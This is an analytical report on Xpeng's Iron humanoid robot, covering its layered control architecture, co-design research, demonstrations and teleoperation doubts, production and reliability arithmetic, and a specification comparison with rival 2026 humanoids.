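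Xpeng also reuses technology across its cars and robots, though each keeps its own specialised abilities, as Monika reported. A robot data facility covers more than 250 situations and 15 kinds of job, using data-processing and evaluation tools from the car business. A talk abstract from NYU (2025) describes VLA 2.0 as one platform for everything from autonomous vehicles to robotics.

The more closely Xpeng fits a model to Iron's body, the less of it will work in other machines, such as cars. A car's model has to control steering, acceleration and braking, while Iron's has to control 76 degrees of freedom and keep the robot balanced even when it is standing still.

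### One request through the three layers

Xpeng's Turing embodied intelligence architecture, also called VLA 3.0 or the Turing Physical AI Architecture, divides the work among three layers above the hardware. According to 杨 (2026), in *小鹏发布图灵具身智能架构VLA 3.0*, System 2 is nicknamed the "brain", System 1 the "cerebellum" (the part of a human brain that coordinates movement) and System 0 "instinct". Confusingly, the model inside System 1 of VLA 3.0 is called VLA 2.0.

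Xpeng has published the duties of each layer but no worked example. Suppose that a salesperson tells Iron, "Bring the visitor a brochure."

System 2 works out the goal and plans the task. It has to identify which visitor and which brochure the salesperson means, and find the brochures. The plan might be to walk to the rack, take one brochure, return to the visitor, hold out the brochure and let go when the visitor pulls.

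System 1 determines Iron's movements from camera images and the current state of its body. It steers the robot around an open car door, stops it within reach of the rack and guides its fingers to the edge of the top brochure.

System 0 controls the joints in real time. Raising an arm moves the robot's centre of mass forward, so the hips and ankles have to compensate. Meanwhile, the fingers must hold the paper without creasing it.

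Information also travels upwards. If the fingers close to less than the thickness of a brochure, they have missed it, and System 1 can try again from another angle. After several failures, System 2 might have the robot look for another rack or ask the salesperson for help.

System 2 is the slowest layer and System 0 the fastest, but Xpeng has not said how often each one runs. The American robot maker Figure published these rates for Helix, a similar two-layer system, in 2025. Its upper layer ran seven to nine times a second and its lower layer 200 times.

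### What a new hand or a heavier arm changes

The layers do not completely separate the brain from the body. The table gives likely effects of two changes to the hardware.

| Layer | A hand with a different arrangement of joints | An arm 400 g heavier at the hand |
|---|---|---|
| System 2 | Some tasks become possible or impossible, such as separating two glossy brochures | The robot may have to refuse heavier objects |
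| System 1 | Old recordings of finger movements no longer match the joints | Reaching and stopping take longer, so movements need new timing |
| System 0 | Every finger motor needs new calibration and force limits | The balance and arm controllers need new values for mass and inertia |

The heavier arm shows why the size of an effect is hard to guess. With human proportions, each arm of a 62 kg robot would weigh about 3 kg. An extra 400 g held 60 cm in front of the shoulder moves the whole robot's centre of mass forward by less than 4 mm, which a standing robot can easily correct. But the arm's moment of inertia, its resistance to a change in rotation, rises by about a third, because a weight's contribution is proportional to the square of its distance from the shoulder. With the same torque, the arm would accelerate about a quarter more slowly. If the controller didn't allow for this, the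 arm would reach the brochure late and overshoot when stopping.

Some changes don't require retraining. Engineers often train a controller in simulation with randomly varied masses, friction and motor strengths, so that it can tolerate differences between the simulation and a real robot. Such a controller might handle the extra 400 g, though with less speed or precision. It would probably not handle a missing finger joint unless its training had included that case.

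Faster training would also reduce the time needed to retrain Iron's models after a change to its body. Xpeng claims that AI agents now run the training loop for the latest version of VLA 2.0, making training 10 to 12 times faster. If Iron's models benefited equally, a 30-day retraining run would take about three days. However, Xpeng reported this gain for the model in its cars, and a new hand also needs new recordings, which faster training does not provide.

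### Research on co-design

Researchers use the term co-design for choosing a robot's body and controller together. Let b be a body, described by its limb lengths, weights and motors, let c be a controller, and let J(b, c) be the score of the pair on some task. Ordinary development fixes one body, b₀, and looks for the best controller for it. Co-design looks for

max over b of [max over c of J(b, c)].

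The best pair of body and controller can't score lower than b₀ with its best controller, because b₀ is one of the bodies under consideration. But that pair is hard to find. Just 20 adjustable features with three options each give 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible bodies, and researchers have to train a controller for each body they want to judge fairly.

Early walking machines showed how much a well-designed body can do by itself. In *Passive Dynamic Walking* (1990), the engineer Tad McGeer described a two-legged machine that walked down a gentle slope without motors or a computer. Its legs swung like pendulums, and their length, weight and curved feet produced a stable step. In *Efficient Bipedal Robots Based on Passive-Dynamic Walkers* (2005), Collins, Ruina and colleagues added small motors to let similar machines walk on level ground. Their Cornell robot used about 0.2 joules to carry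 each newton of its weight one metre, similar to a person. They estimated 3.2 joules for Honda's humanoid ASIMO, 16 times as much. But ASIMO could turn and climb stairs, while the Cornell robot could do little except walk forward on a flat floor.

People designed those walkers, but in *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994), Karl Sims had a computer design simulated animals. His program built each animal out of blocks, gave it its own control circuit, and scored it on tasks such as swimming and walking. It kept the best fifth of a population of about 300 and replaced the rest with altered or combined copies of the survivors. Some creatures came to swim like snakes, and others paddled. Six years later, Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack used a 3D printer to build machines designed by a similar process, and these could crawl across a real surface.

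In *Scalable co-optimization of morphology and control in embodied machines* (2018), Cheney and colleagues explained that the search often gets stuck because a controller becomes specialised for its current body. A better leg can therefore score worse at first, and the program discards it too soon. They gave the controller time to adapt to each new body before comparing that body with the others. Robot makers face the same problem. If Xpeng tested a new hand with software tuned for the old one, the new hand would look worse than it was.

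Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021), in *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution*, ran the search on a much larger scale. Each run started with 576 simulated bodies and tried about 4,000 in all, giving each one 5 million simulated steps in which to learn. A run took about 16 hours on 1,152 processors. Over the generations, the program found bodies that learned the same skill faster. Bodies that evolved on rough ground while moving an object also did better on new tasks than those that evolved on flat ground. This is good evidence for part of Xpeng's claim, since the body affected how easily the brain learned. However, the study used simple simulated animals that did not have to be manufactured.

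The search methods are still improving. *BodyGen* (2025) reported an average gain of 60% over earlier automated co-design methods in simulated tasks. This figure does not show how the results compare with a body designed by a good engineer.

There is less evidence for humanoids. In *Optimization of Humanoid Robot Designs for Human-Robot Ergonomic Payload Lifting*, Sartore, Rapetti and Pucci (2022) started from an older robot, iCub, and calculated the dimensions and weights of parts for ergoCub, a humanoid meant to lift loads together with a person. The new design could handle loads at heights of 0.8 to 1.5 m, compared with 0.8 to 1.2 m for iCub, and used about 33% less energy. The gain is substantial, but it applies to one task and comes from a model of the robot.

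Fay and colleagues applied co-design to robot hands in *Cross-embodied Co-design for Dexterous Hands* (2025). They trained a single controller that takes a description of the hand as an input and can operate many different hands, so they didn't have to train a new one for each candidate. The computer used this controller to compare designs with different joints, fingers and palms. The tasks included turning an object within the hand. Designing, training and building a working physical hand took less than 24 hours in total. A company that makes its own hands could try something similar, although a hand that has to last for years of showroom work needs far more than a day of testing.

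Other researchers design the body by hand but with machine learning in mind, which is closer to what Xpeng describes than a computer search for the best design. *ToddlerBot* (Shi et al., 2025) describes a humanoid 56 cm tall, with 30 driven joints and parts that cost less than US$6,000. Its designers made it easy to calibrate and to simulate accurately, so controllers trained in simulation can run on the real robot without further training.

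### The kind of joint development Xpeng has shown

Xpeng has shown evidence that its engineers work together. It designs its own chips and actuators, trains its own models and records data with its own robots. Xpeng states in the release that it designs the software, models, control and body in coordination. Eight generations of prototypes also gave its teams many chances to learn from each other's problems.

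There is no public evidence that Xpeng uses automated co-design. The company has not described a search over different bodies, or a case where controller tests led to a particular change in a joint. The reduction from 82 to 76 degrees of freedom could be such a case, but lower cost or easier assembly would explain it just as well.

Research by Xpeng's robotics staff points towards better models rather than bodies chosen by computer. *XPACE* (Wei, Bai and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by XPENG Robotics staff, is about joint modelling of the world and of actions. "Joint" means that a model learns both to predict what will happen and to choose what to do, not that it helps to design the robot.

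The best-documented example of Xpeng fitting software to hardware comes from cars. Ordinary vision-language models take several seconds per run on Nvidia's Orin chip, which is far too slow for driving. According to 新浪科技's *登顶Waymo智驾榜单，12个SOTA* (2026), Xpeng designed a compact image-processing network with 650 million parameters and its own software for running models, which together made these models up to 40 times faster. The system plans a car's path 12 times a second on that chip. The work shows that Xpeng can adapt a model closely to a machine's limits, but Xpeng changed only the software. Nvidia had designed the chip, which was already in customers' cars.

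### One model for many bodies

The opposing approach trains one general model on data from many kinds of robot, then adapts it to each. Its supporters argue that objects fall, slide and block paths the same way for every robot. A model that learns this from many robots needs less data from any one of them.

The *Open X-Embodiment* project (2023) tested the idea with data from 22 types of robot. One model, RT-1-X, had an average success rate 50% higher than laboratories' own methods where the laboratories had little data. Where a laboratory had plenty of data, RT-1-X did no better than the same network trained on that laboratory's robot alone. A much larger model, RT-2-X, did better than both. Whether a general model outperforms one trained for a single robot may therefore depend on its size. That would be a problem for a robot like Iron, which runs its models on its own chips and so is limited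 in how large they can be.

Xpeng published a general model, WorldGPT, the day before the main AI Day event. It learns from cars, boats, drones, one-armed and two-armed robots, and humanoids, according to 葉 (2026) in *小鵬發表實體AI模型WorldGPT 汽車與機器人共用單一大腦*. It takes about one second of camera images and an instruction, then generates several seconds of video showing what could happen and plans actions to match. For example, it predicts different movements and folds for the same towel in the same starting position, depending on whether the instruction names the left hand, the right hand or both.

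WorldGPT is too large to run on a robot, so Xpeng keeps it on servers as a "teacher" and uses distillation to train a smaller "student" model for each type of machine. A new type of machine should then need only a little data of its own and one round of distillation.

By 12 November 2026, WorldGPT had taken first place in 12 public tests of driving, robot manipulation, visual understanding and video generation. In Meta-World MT50, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a single robot arm, it completed an average of 95.2% of attempts. It also led a driving test made up of 4,021 recordings of rare road situations from Waymo, the American driverless taxi company. These are excellent results across very different machines, but none of the tests covers humanoid walking, and the arm in Meta-World does not have to balance because its base is fixed.

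新浪科技 concluded from the 12 results that training on different machines strengthened each ability. The rankings alone do not show this, because WorldGPT may have won through its size, its data or better engineering. A fair test would compare it with a second model of the same size, trained with the same computing power on robot arms alone. If WorldGPT still did better with arms, training on cars and boats would have helped.

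Research on walking supports the general approach more directly. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025), Ai and colleagues generated about 1,000 simulated robots with different shapes and joints. Training a controller on more bodies improved its performance on unfamiliar ones more than adding data from the same bodies did. Their best controller could operate two real robots from the Chinese maker Unitree, the four-legged Go2 and the humanoid H1, without training on either.

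*H-Zero* (2025) concentrated on humanoids. Its general controller lasted for up to 81% of the test period in simulation on robots it had not trained on, and it could adapt to a new humanoid with at most 30 minutes of further training. These results suggest that much of walking carries over from one body to another, and that the rest is worth learning for each body but may not take long.

Other carmakers are also combining the two approaches. Xiaomi, which makes phones, cars and robots, intends *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) for both driving and embodied intelligence. In its driving system, a world model summarises the camera pictures, and a separate action model combines that summary with the car's state to plan a path. With this kind of design, developers can reuse the world model in another machine and replace the action model. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) relies on large-scale training,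 with more than 100,000 hours of real-world robot trajectories.

Xpeng's business plans also depend on its models working in bodies it did not design. The Zhongyu 08, one of the Volkswagen cars with Turing chips, also uses Xpeng's driving model, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Wants a Cut of the Global Machine Economy* (2026). Xpeng now also offers its foundation model for the physical world to other companies, and WorldGPT learns from robot arms and boats that Xpeng does not make. These products would be hard to sell if a brain worked well only in a body built by the same company. Xpeng could reply that its engineers fit the technology to each customer's machine, as they did with Volkswagen by jointly developing the cars' electronics.

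### Contact, delay and balance

Defenders of co-design reply that a general model may choose the right action without accurately predicting how a particular body will respond, especially when it touches something. Suppose a command sets a finger's target position 1 mm too far inside the surface of an object. If the fingertip and its joints give way by 1 mm for each newton of force, the error adds 1 newton. If they are ten times stiffer, it adds 10 newtons, enough to crush something fragile. The same command can therefore be harmless with one hand and damaging with another, even though the camera images would be almost the same.

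The acceptable delay also depends on the body. In a simple model of a standing robot, a small lean grows by a factor of e^(t√(g/h)) in t seconds, where h is the height of the centre of mass and g is gravitational acceleration. In a fifth of a second, the lean nearly doubles if the centre of mass is at 95 cm, roughly right for Iron, and triples if it is at 30 cm, closer to ToddlerBot's size. The smaller robot therefore needs faster corrections, even if both run the same model.

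The walking experiments weaken the argument about balance, because a controller can learn to recognise how its body responds and adjust. They provide less evidence about contact. Feet press on the floor in fairly similar ways, whereas hands differ in their joints, padding and sensors, and the robot has to handle thousands of objects. A general model is likely to do well in System 2, because recognising an object such as a brochure does not depend on the design of the robot's hands. The case for fitting brain to body is stronger for System 0 and the parts of System 1 that control the hands.

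Xpeng's system already follows this division to some extent, with a general teacher model on its servers and a specialised student model on each machine. The disagreement is therefore mostly about where to spend extra money. If Iron usually fails because it misunderstands requests, Xpeng should improve the general model. If it usually understands but drops the brochure, Xpeng should improve the hands and hand control first. Xpeng has not published how often each kind of failure happens.

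### What would support Xpeng's claim

Xpeng could start with two hands it has already built, the 2025 version with 22 degrees of freedom and the 2026 version with 21. It would train a controller for each hand on the same amount of data, then try both controllers on both hands after converting the commands for the missing joint. If each controller did much better on the hand it was trained on, this would show that the software depends on the body.

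It would not yet show that developing them together is worth the cost. To show that, Xpeng would need to compare two projects with the same budget. One would settle the body's design at the start and spend the whole budget on the model. The other would spend part of the budget on changing the body in response to the model's failures. A third project should adapt the best available general model with the same number of hours of data from Iron, because many of Xpeng's competitors would choose that approach.

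*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* gives a small example of the controls such a test needs. To measure the effect of adding its world model to a driving system, the researchers kept the action model, training budget and data split the same. Comparing Iron with last year's version would be much less informative, because its motors, software and training data may all have changed at once.

The robots should then do the same jobs, including fetching brochures of unfamiliar sizes from unfamiliar racks, while the testers count failures, falls and requests for help. The testers need about 200 attempts per robot to distinguish a 90% success rate from an 80% one with reasonable confidence. At three minutes per attempt, each robot would need ten hours.

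## Demonstrations, factory checks and an earlier work trial

Xpeng has demonstrated Iron in public several times since November 2025. By that month, it had already tried the robot in its own car production for a year. Audiences could judge the demonstrations for themselves, but the only account of the plant trial comes from He Xiaopeng. The trial is still the better guide to Iron as a worker, because the robot had a job to do and could be compared with employees.

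### The catwalk of November 2025

The 2025 version of Iron walked across the stage at AI Day so smoothly that some viewers suspected there was a person inside. Staff responded by cutting open one of its legs on stage, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

The exposed actuators showed that there was no actor inside the robot. The suspicion that there was one is decent evidence that the walk looked human, since a shuffling machine would not have raised it. The open leg did not show how the robot was being controlled, and the walk across a flat stage did not involve stairs, obstacles or the hands.

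A year later, 宋思杭 (2026) reported from the 2026 event for the Chinese business site Huxiu, in *小鹏造机器人，没有订单也可以先量产*, that people no longer suspected Iron was an actor. They now complained about the planned software fees and asked whether the robot could do useful work.

### The walk off the production line

On 8 September 2026, the first unit from Xpeng's new production line walked out of the assembly hall in front of invited guests and cameras. 创业最前线 reported that the workshop was tens of metres long, and that the robot's soft body swayed slightly at each step while its arms hung naturally. He Xiaopeng then hung an employee badge around its neck. CleanTechnica's *XPENG IRON Autonomously Walks Off Production Line* quotes Xpeng's claim that the robot walked "without human assistance or remote control".

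The technology magazine Stuff was less impressed, saying that walking is no great feat for a humanoid once the basic software is installed and that the robot looked less sleek than in the marketing pictures. That is fair, but the walk has a practical use. 快科技 reported that the production line has no hoists or conveyor, so each finished robot walks off it. Like driving a new car out of the factory, this tests the battery, leg actuators, balance sensors and wiring together, though not the hands.

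The first unit off the line may also have differed from the robot Xpeng will sell. CleanTechnica gave its height and weight as those of the 2025 version, while 快科技 gave those of the 2024 version. The robot shown in November is smaller and lighter than either. Both outlets may have copied old specifications, but if either was right, Xpeng changed the body after the first unit left the line and would have to repeat some of its checks on the new one.

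### AI Day 2026

Xpeng showed seven Irons at its AI Day on 25 November 2026, held at He Xiaopeng's old university, the South China University of Technology. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., one of them walked on, gave a speech in Chinese and English, chatted with He Xiaopeng and walked back to its charging spot. 宋思杭 heard the loudest cheers of the day when Iron came on. The robots also talked with visitors.

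The speech shows that Iron can speak two languages clearly while standing and gesturing, but it is weak evidence of understanding because Xpeng could have written every word beforehand. The chat is better evidence, although He Xiaopeng chose the questions and knows what the robot does well. Visitors' questions are better still, since Xpeng could not prepare an answer to each one.

Xpeng showed seven robots, which makes it less likely that it has only one carefully tuned machine. Only one of the seven gave the speech, so the others may not be able to do the same things.

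### The Guangzhou Auto Show

The auto show, which opened on 27 November, was a harder test because the public could approach the robots. Eight Irons worked at Xpeng's stand. Visitors shook the robots' hands, held up objects for them to identify, and asked them to compare car models and comment on the visitors' clothes, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *人形机器人成小鹏汽车广州车展“主角”* (2026).

On the first day, He Xiaopeng led three of the robots through the hall to the stand of Xiaomi, a competitor. Southern Metropolis Daily reported that they followed him without a premade map and avoided people and obstacles. This is the most demanding movement Iron has shown in public, since a crowd is much less predictable than a stage. But following a person is easier than finding a route alone, because the person in front picks the gaps. No published account gives the distance or the number of times staff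 stepped in.

Li Xiaoshuang, a vice president of Xiaomi's car business, held up a box at the Xiaomi stand and asked Iron what was in it. Iron recognised popcorn, answered a question about it with its own limits in mind, and suggested an alternative. A question from a competitor's executive is more convincing than one from Xpeng's chairman, unless the two companies arranged it. The exchange tested vision and conversation, but Iron did not have to open the box or pick up a piece.

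Two short posts come closest to independent hands-on accounts. In *小鹏机器人IRON与人类交流展示拟人肢体语言* (2026), the car blogger MotorGogo found that Iron's body language made it seem more natural and less stiff in conversation. A visitor who posts as 38号工位 could not get close enough to try the robot at AI Day, but got a turn by queuing at the auto show. The visitor wrote in *广州车展小鹏IRON排队互动秩序井然* (2026) that Iron did much better with one person at a time than with a crowd talking at once.

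Part of the difference comes from distance, because the power of a voice falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. If one visitor speaks from 1 m away and three others speak equally loudly from 2 m, the three voices together reach the robot with 75% (3 × ¼) of the first visitor's power. Iron then has to use the direction of each voice, or the sight of moving lips, to separate them. A showroom is quieter than an auto show, but families often shop for a car together and interrupt each other.

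He Xiaopeng told Southern Metropolis Daily that the auto show did not count as commercial use. He wanted to test and refine the product in a real setting and to get the developers out of the laboratory. 爱范儿's *小鹏集团亮相2026广州车展* (2026), which follows Xpeng's wording, was more confident and described the robots as formally starting work and staying on duty throughout the show.

### Whether people were controlling the robots

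Outsiders could not check Xpeng's claim that the robots ran without teleoperation, because radio commands are invisible. Even detecting a radio signal would not prove teleoperation, since staff need a wireless link for Iron's remote stop control.

People can also help a robot in several ways, some of which a claim of "no remote control" does not exclude.

| Kind of help | What the person does | What would expose it |
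|---|---|---|
| Full teleoperation | Moves the robot's arms and hands with gloves or a motion-capture suit | Cutting the wireless link |
| Steering | Sets direction and speed with a joystick while software keeps the balance | Cutting the wireless link |
| Prompting | Picks the next gesture or types an answer | Cutting the link, then asking an unexpected question |
| Preparation | Writes the speech or plans the route beforehand | Changing the questions or moving the furniture |

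Nearly every stage show includes some preparation, which is different from teleoperation. CleanTechnica noted that robot demonstrations usually rely on either remote control or movements programmed in advance. A robot can repeat a planned route without a remote operator and still be unable to cope with a chair in its way.

Some indirect evidence supports Xpeng's claim. Eight robots talking with different visitors would have needed several hidden operators for long periods. Iron's trouble with crowds also looks more like a weakness of speech software than of a human operator, who would probably follow a group conversation somewhat better through the same microphones. Neither point is strong, and neither rules out occasional help from operators.

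Xpeng could settle quite easily whether Iron is being operated remotely, because the robot does most of its computing onboard. An outside tester could switch off every wireless link except a separate emergency stop, rearrange the room and choose the tasks. If Iron still found its way and answered questions about the cars, nobody could be operating it from a distance.

### Touch, hand skill and endurance

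A stage demonstration is well suited to showing a robot walking and talking. The floor is flat, the lighting is steady, and the audience would notice a fall or a foolish answer. Grip is much harder to judge from a distance. Unless the robot handles something fragile or slippery, the audience cannot tell whether its hand has 375 touch sensors or none.

The auto show involved more contact, but it was simple. For a fist bump or a high five, Iron only has to hold its hand in the right place. A handshake needs a controlled grip, though a weak preset squeeze would be enough for most visitors. Touch sensing would matter if a visitor had a very small hand or pulled away suddenly, but nobody has published measurements for either case.

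Short demonstrations also provide little evidence of endurance. If failures occur at random, on average once every M hours, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−T/M), which is 5% when M is about T/3. A faultless 15-minute appearance therefore gives 95% confidence only that the average time between failures is longer than about five minutes.

To have a 90% chance of completing an eight-hour shift without a failure, a robot must average about 76 hours between failures. Showing this with 95% confidence takes roughly 228 hours without a failure, or 28 shifts. Eight robots could run those hours in four or five days, even with breaks for charging. Xpeng may therefore have learned a good deal about Iron's reliability at the auto show, but it has not released how many faults occurred or how often staff had to help.

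A stand that is always staffed is weak evidence of any one robot's reliability. At Xpeng's advertised charging rate, an average of six or seven of the eight robots would be available, so one could stop for repairs without visitors noticing.

### The production line

Xpeng claims that more than 80% of the line's core processes are automated. He Xiaopeng went further at AI Day, describing a "fully automated" assembly line, according to Gasgoo. The 80% figure is safer, but humanoid.guide's *XPeng commissions production line for IRON humanoid robot* noted that Xpeng had not said which assembly and test processes it includes.

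A production line can automate most of its steps and still need a lot of manual work. If 80 automated steps took one minute each and 20 manual steps took ten minutes each, people would do 200 of the 280 minutes of work. According to 杨杰 (2026), in *具身智能泡沫褪去，车企“造人”要过三道生死关*, Iron's hands, smallest joints, finger and wrist wiring, and soft skin still need a lot of manual work. These parts are in the roughly 15% of Iron's supply chain that does not overlap with that of Xpeng's cars.

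Manual work would also make it hard to reach the target Kitson reported, one robot every 2.5 minutes. If a worker needed 50 minutes to assemble and wire a hand, Xpeng would need 20 people working in parallel on left hands and another 20 on right hands. 快科技 reported a slower near-term target, a capacity of more than 1,000 robots a month, or about one every ten minutes in single eight-hour shifts. At one robot every 2.5 minutes, the same shifts would produce about 4,000 a month.

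The speed of the line also matters less if many robots need repairs before they leave it. 杨杰 put first-pass yield, the share of units that pass every check without rework, at only 60 to 75%. This range may describe the industry rather than Xpeng's line, but it is plausible for such a complicated machine. If each of a robot's 76 joints had a 99.5% chance of passing, independently of the others, 68% of robots would pass on every joint (0.995⁷⁶). At 99.9% per joint, 93% would. If a line made 192 robots per shift with a yield of 60 to 75%, 48 to 77 of them would need rework.

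Xpeng's automated line should help here, because a machine repeats a step more consistently than a person and can record what it did. 创业最前线 explained that these records let engineers trace a fault to assembly, testing or calibration. 杨杰 observed that a demonstration robot does not need this, because engineers can tune it by hand and stop it whenever something breaks.

Factory checks confirm only that a unit matches its design, for instance that an elbow bends to the specified angle or a camera points in the right direction. Engineers call this verification. Validation means showing that the design does the job, such as guiding visitors for a full shift. A robot can pass every inspection and still be useless if its design is wrong.

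According to Gasgoo, He Xiaopeng said the first Iron had cleared "production validation". This most likely concerns whether the factory can build the robot correctly, rather than how well the robot works. 创业最前线 listed figures a customer would need to judge its performance, including the share of tasks it completes, how often a person has to take over and how quickly it recovers from a fault. Xpeng has not published any of them.

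### The screw-tightening trial

Xpeng has tried Iron in one real job for long enough to learn whether the design suited it, and found that it did not. He Xiaopeng described the trial at the 2025 AI Day, according to *Xpeng AI Day XXXX*, a summary on an investors' forum. For a year, the company had Iron tighten screws with a drill on its assembly line, which it considered the easiest human task to replace. The robot performed worse than employees, and repairs and replacement parts cost too much.

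This account deserves more weight than most of Xpeng's claims because it was unfavourable to the company's own product. It also contradicted earlier publicity. *XPeng's AI humanoid robot aiming for mass production in 2026* had presented precision assembly as something Iron's hands could do. However, Xpeng had a reason to give this account, since it supported the new plan to start in showrooms. The summary gives no failure rate, speed or cost.

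The hands are the parts most likely to have worn out. When a screw reaches the end of its thread, the drill twists back against the hand holding it. If the tightening torque is 5 newton-metres and the hand grips the drill 10 cm from its axis, the hand has to resist a sudden force of 50 newtons, about the weight of 5 kg. At one screw every 15 seconds, this happens 1,920 times in an eight-hour shift. Such jolts damage small gears and finger joints much more than a steady load does.

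By a rough calculation, a hand that wore out in ten weeks, after about 96,000 screws, would cost as much as a worker, even without counting the rest of the robot. 杨杰 put the hands at 25% of the cost of a humanoid. If a production Iron costs 150,000 yuan to build, as He Xiaopeng's profit forecast implies, one hand costs about 18,750 yuan, or ten weeks' pay for a worker who costs 8,000 yuan a month. The hands in the trial were an earlier design and may have cost more.

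Xpeng has since claimed ten million tests for key parts. A hand that survived 1% of that number under drilling loads would have lasted slightly longer than those ten weeks. Xpeng has not said whether any hand lasted that long.

Screw-tightening was also an odd choice for a robot with human-like hands. An ordinary industrial arm can do it with a powered screwdriver bolted to its end, and has no fingers to wear out and no need to balance. The result is therefore strong evidence against using this robot to tighten screws, but weaker evidence against using it for factory work that a fixed arm cannot do, such as walking between machines to inspect them. In September 2026, Xpeng's plans for its own sites still included inspections and handling small items, according to Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026).

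Showroom work avoids most of the problems the robot had in the plant. A robot guide mainly points and waves, so its hands should last longer. It also doesn't have to keep pace with a moving assembly line. A salesperson can usually correct a wrong answer, whereas a car can leave the factory with a loose screw.

But the move to showrooms avoids the problem with the hands without solving it. He Xiaopeng still expects humanoids to work widely in factories and homes one day, though later than his competitors predict. In both places, they will have to grip things thousands of times a day. A successful year in Xpeng's stores would be little evidence that the hands can withstand that much use.

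The store trials might not prove that other shops should buy Iron. 宋思杭 pointed out that another retailer would have to connect the robot to its own customer records and sales system. Xpeng's staff can also call the developers when something goes wrong. The most useful result of the trials would be the number of hours Iron works without that help, because He Xiaopeng said the hard part is building robots that cover their costs without constant human assistance.

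## Other humanoid robots announced in 2026

Other makers announced or upgraded several full-size humanoids in 2026 and published enough about five of them for a comparison with Iron.

Boston Dynamics (2026), an American company that Hyundai controls, unveiled the product version of its Atlas robot in Las Vegas on 5 January. Atlas is for factories, and its first users are Hyundai and Google DeepMind. The Shanghai company AGIBOT (2026) introduced the A3 on 18 April, mainly for shows and customer engagement. On 20 July, AGIBOT (2026) added the A3 Ultra, which is Iron's closest rival because it is designed for service work in public places. 1X, which started in Norway and is now based in California, gave its home robot NEO new hands in July. Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, which moves loads in warehouses and factories, on 15 September, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robot humanoïde Digit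 5* (2026).

Tesla and Figure offer less to compare. Tesla's Optimus V3 is eight months late, and Elon Musk still gave no launch date at the December shareholder meeting, according to 中财网's *马斯克承认Optimus V3延期8个月 明年Q4才能规模化量产* (2026). *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reported that early production had begun although parts of the design were still changing. Figure's current robot, Figure 03, dates from 2025. *Figure CEO Brett Adcock* (Koetsier, 2026) reported in November that the company had fully designed its successor, but Figure's *F.02 Decommission* (2026) shows that the new robot had not launched by the end of September.

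Two full-size Chinese humanoids, Unitree's H2 and EngineAI's T800, came out in late 2025. The T800 came out too early to be included in the table, but it is useful for checking prices and joint counts.

In the table, "not disclosed" means the maker's release or data sheet gives no figure, and "no figure found" means press coverage gives none. The Atlas column combines the launch release with a data sheet, Boston Dynamics' *Embodied Manufacturing Intelligence* (2026). Most of the NEO column comes from *1X NEO Review (2026)* (Mchunu, 2026), which repeats 1X's specifications.

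| | Iron | AGIBOT A3 Ultra | AGIBOT A3 | Atlas | NEO | Digit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 170 cm | 174 cm | 173 cm | 190 cm | 168 cm | 180 cm |
| Weight | 62 kg | 60 kg | 55 kg | 90 kg | 30 kg | 129 kg |
| Degrees of freedom with hands | 76 | 51 active (hands probably included) | not disclosed | 56 (share of hands not disclosed) | 75 | no figure found |
| Degrees of freedom without hands | 34 | not disclosed | not disclosed | not disclosed | 31 | no figure found |
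| Touch sensing | more than 1,500 points on hands, arms, buttocks, legs and feet | not disclosed | shoulders | fingers and palms | hands | no figure found |
| Onboard computing | three Turing chips, 2,250 TOPS | Nvidia Thor | not disclosed | not disclosed | no figure found | no figure found |
| Battery and running time | 1.5 hours from a 20-minute charge | up to 8 hours "combined", swappable | 10 hours, 10-second swap | 4 hours, or 2 with heavy lifting; 3-minute swap | 842 Wh, about 4 hours | 9-minute charge, "20 hours" (meaning unclear) |
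| Payload | not disclosed | 5 kg per arm | not disclosed | 50 kg briefly, 30 kg sustained, 20 kg in one hand | 8 kg per arm, 25 kg carried | no figure found |
| Price | above 300,000 yuan (about US$45,000) | not disclosed | not disclosed | not disclosed | US$20,000, or US$499 a month | no figure found |
| Intended work | showroom and museum guide | public-facing service | shows, education, customer engagement | factory and warehouse tasks | housework | moving loads in warehouses and factories |

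### Why the figures are hard to compare

Hands distort comparisons of joint counts more than anything else. Iron has 76 degrees of freedom, 42 of them in its hands. The other 34 are comparable with the counts from makers that leave the hands out. NEO has 31 without hands: seven in each arm, six in each leg, three in the neck and two in the spine. The T800 has 29, plus seven in each three-fingered hand, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *EngineAI taking orders for 'worker robot'*. Excluding hands, Iron therefore has only five more joints than the T800, although comparing its total of 76 with the T800's 29 would suggest well over twice as many.

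钟 (2026), in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*, reported that NEO's new hand has 25 degrees of freedom, 22 in the fingers and palm and three in the wrist. An arm with seven degrees of freedom normally includes those three already. The correct total for the robot is 75, because adding two hands of 25 to the 31 in the rest of the body would count the wrists twice and give 81.

AGIBOT does not say whether the A3 Ultra's 51 degrees of freedom include the hands. The company launched a separate hand with 20 active degrees of freedom, the OmniHand 3 Ultra-M, on the same day as the A3 Ultra. If the total included two of these hands, 11 would remain for the rest of the robot, fewer than a normal pair of legs needs. AGIBOT's smaller X2 EDU has 29 across its body. If the A3 Ultra's body is similar, 22 remain for the hands, or 11 each, so the robot probably comes with a simpler hand than the OmniHand 3 Ultra-M.

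These counts also cast doubt on Xpeng's claim that Iron has more than twice the industry average, which would require an average below 38. The A3 Ultra, Atlas and NEO average 61, and Iron exceeds that by about a quarter. Xpeng may have included many cheaper robots with simple hands, or compared its own total with figures that exclude the hands.

AGIBOT counts "active", or motor-driven, degrees of freedom. All 25 in NEO's hand and wrist are also motor-driven, according to IT之家's *1X发布Neo机器人机械手* (2026). Xpeng and Boston Dynamics don't describe their totals as active, so these could include passive or coupled joints. NEO's lead over Iron in motor-driven joints could therefore be larger than one per hand.

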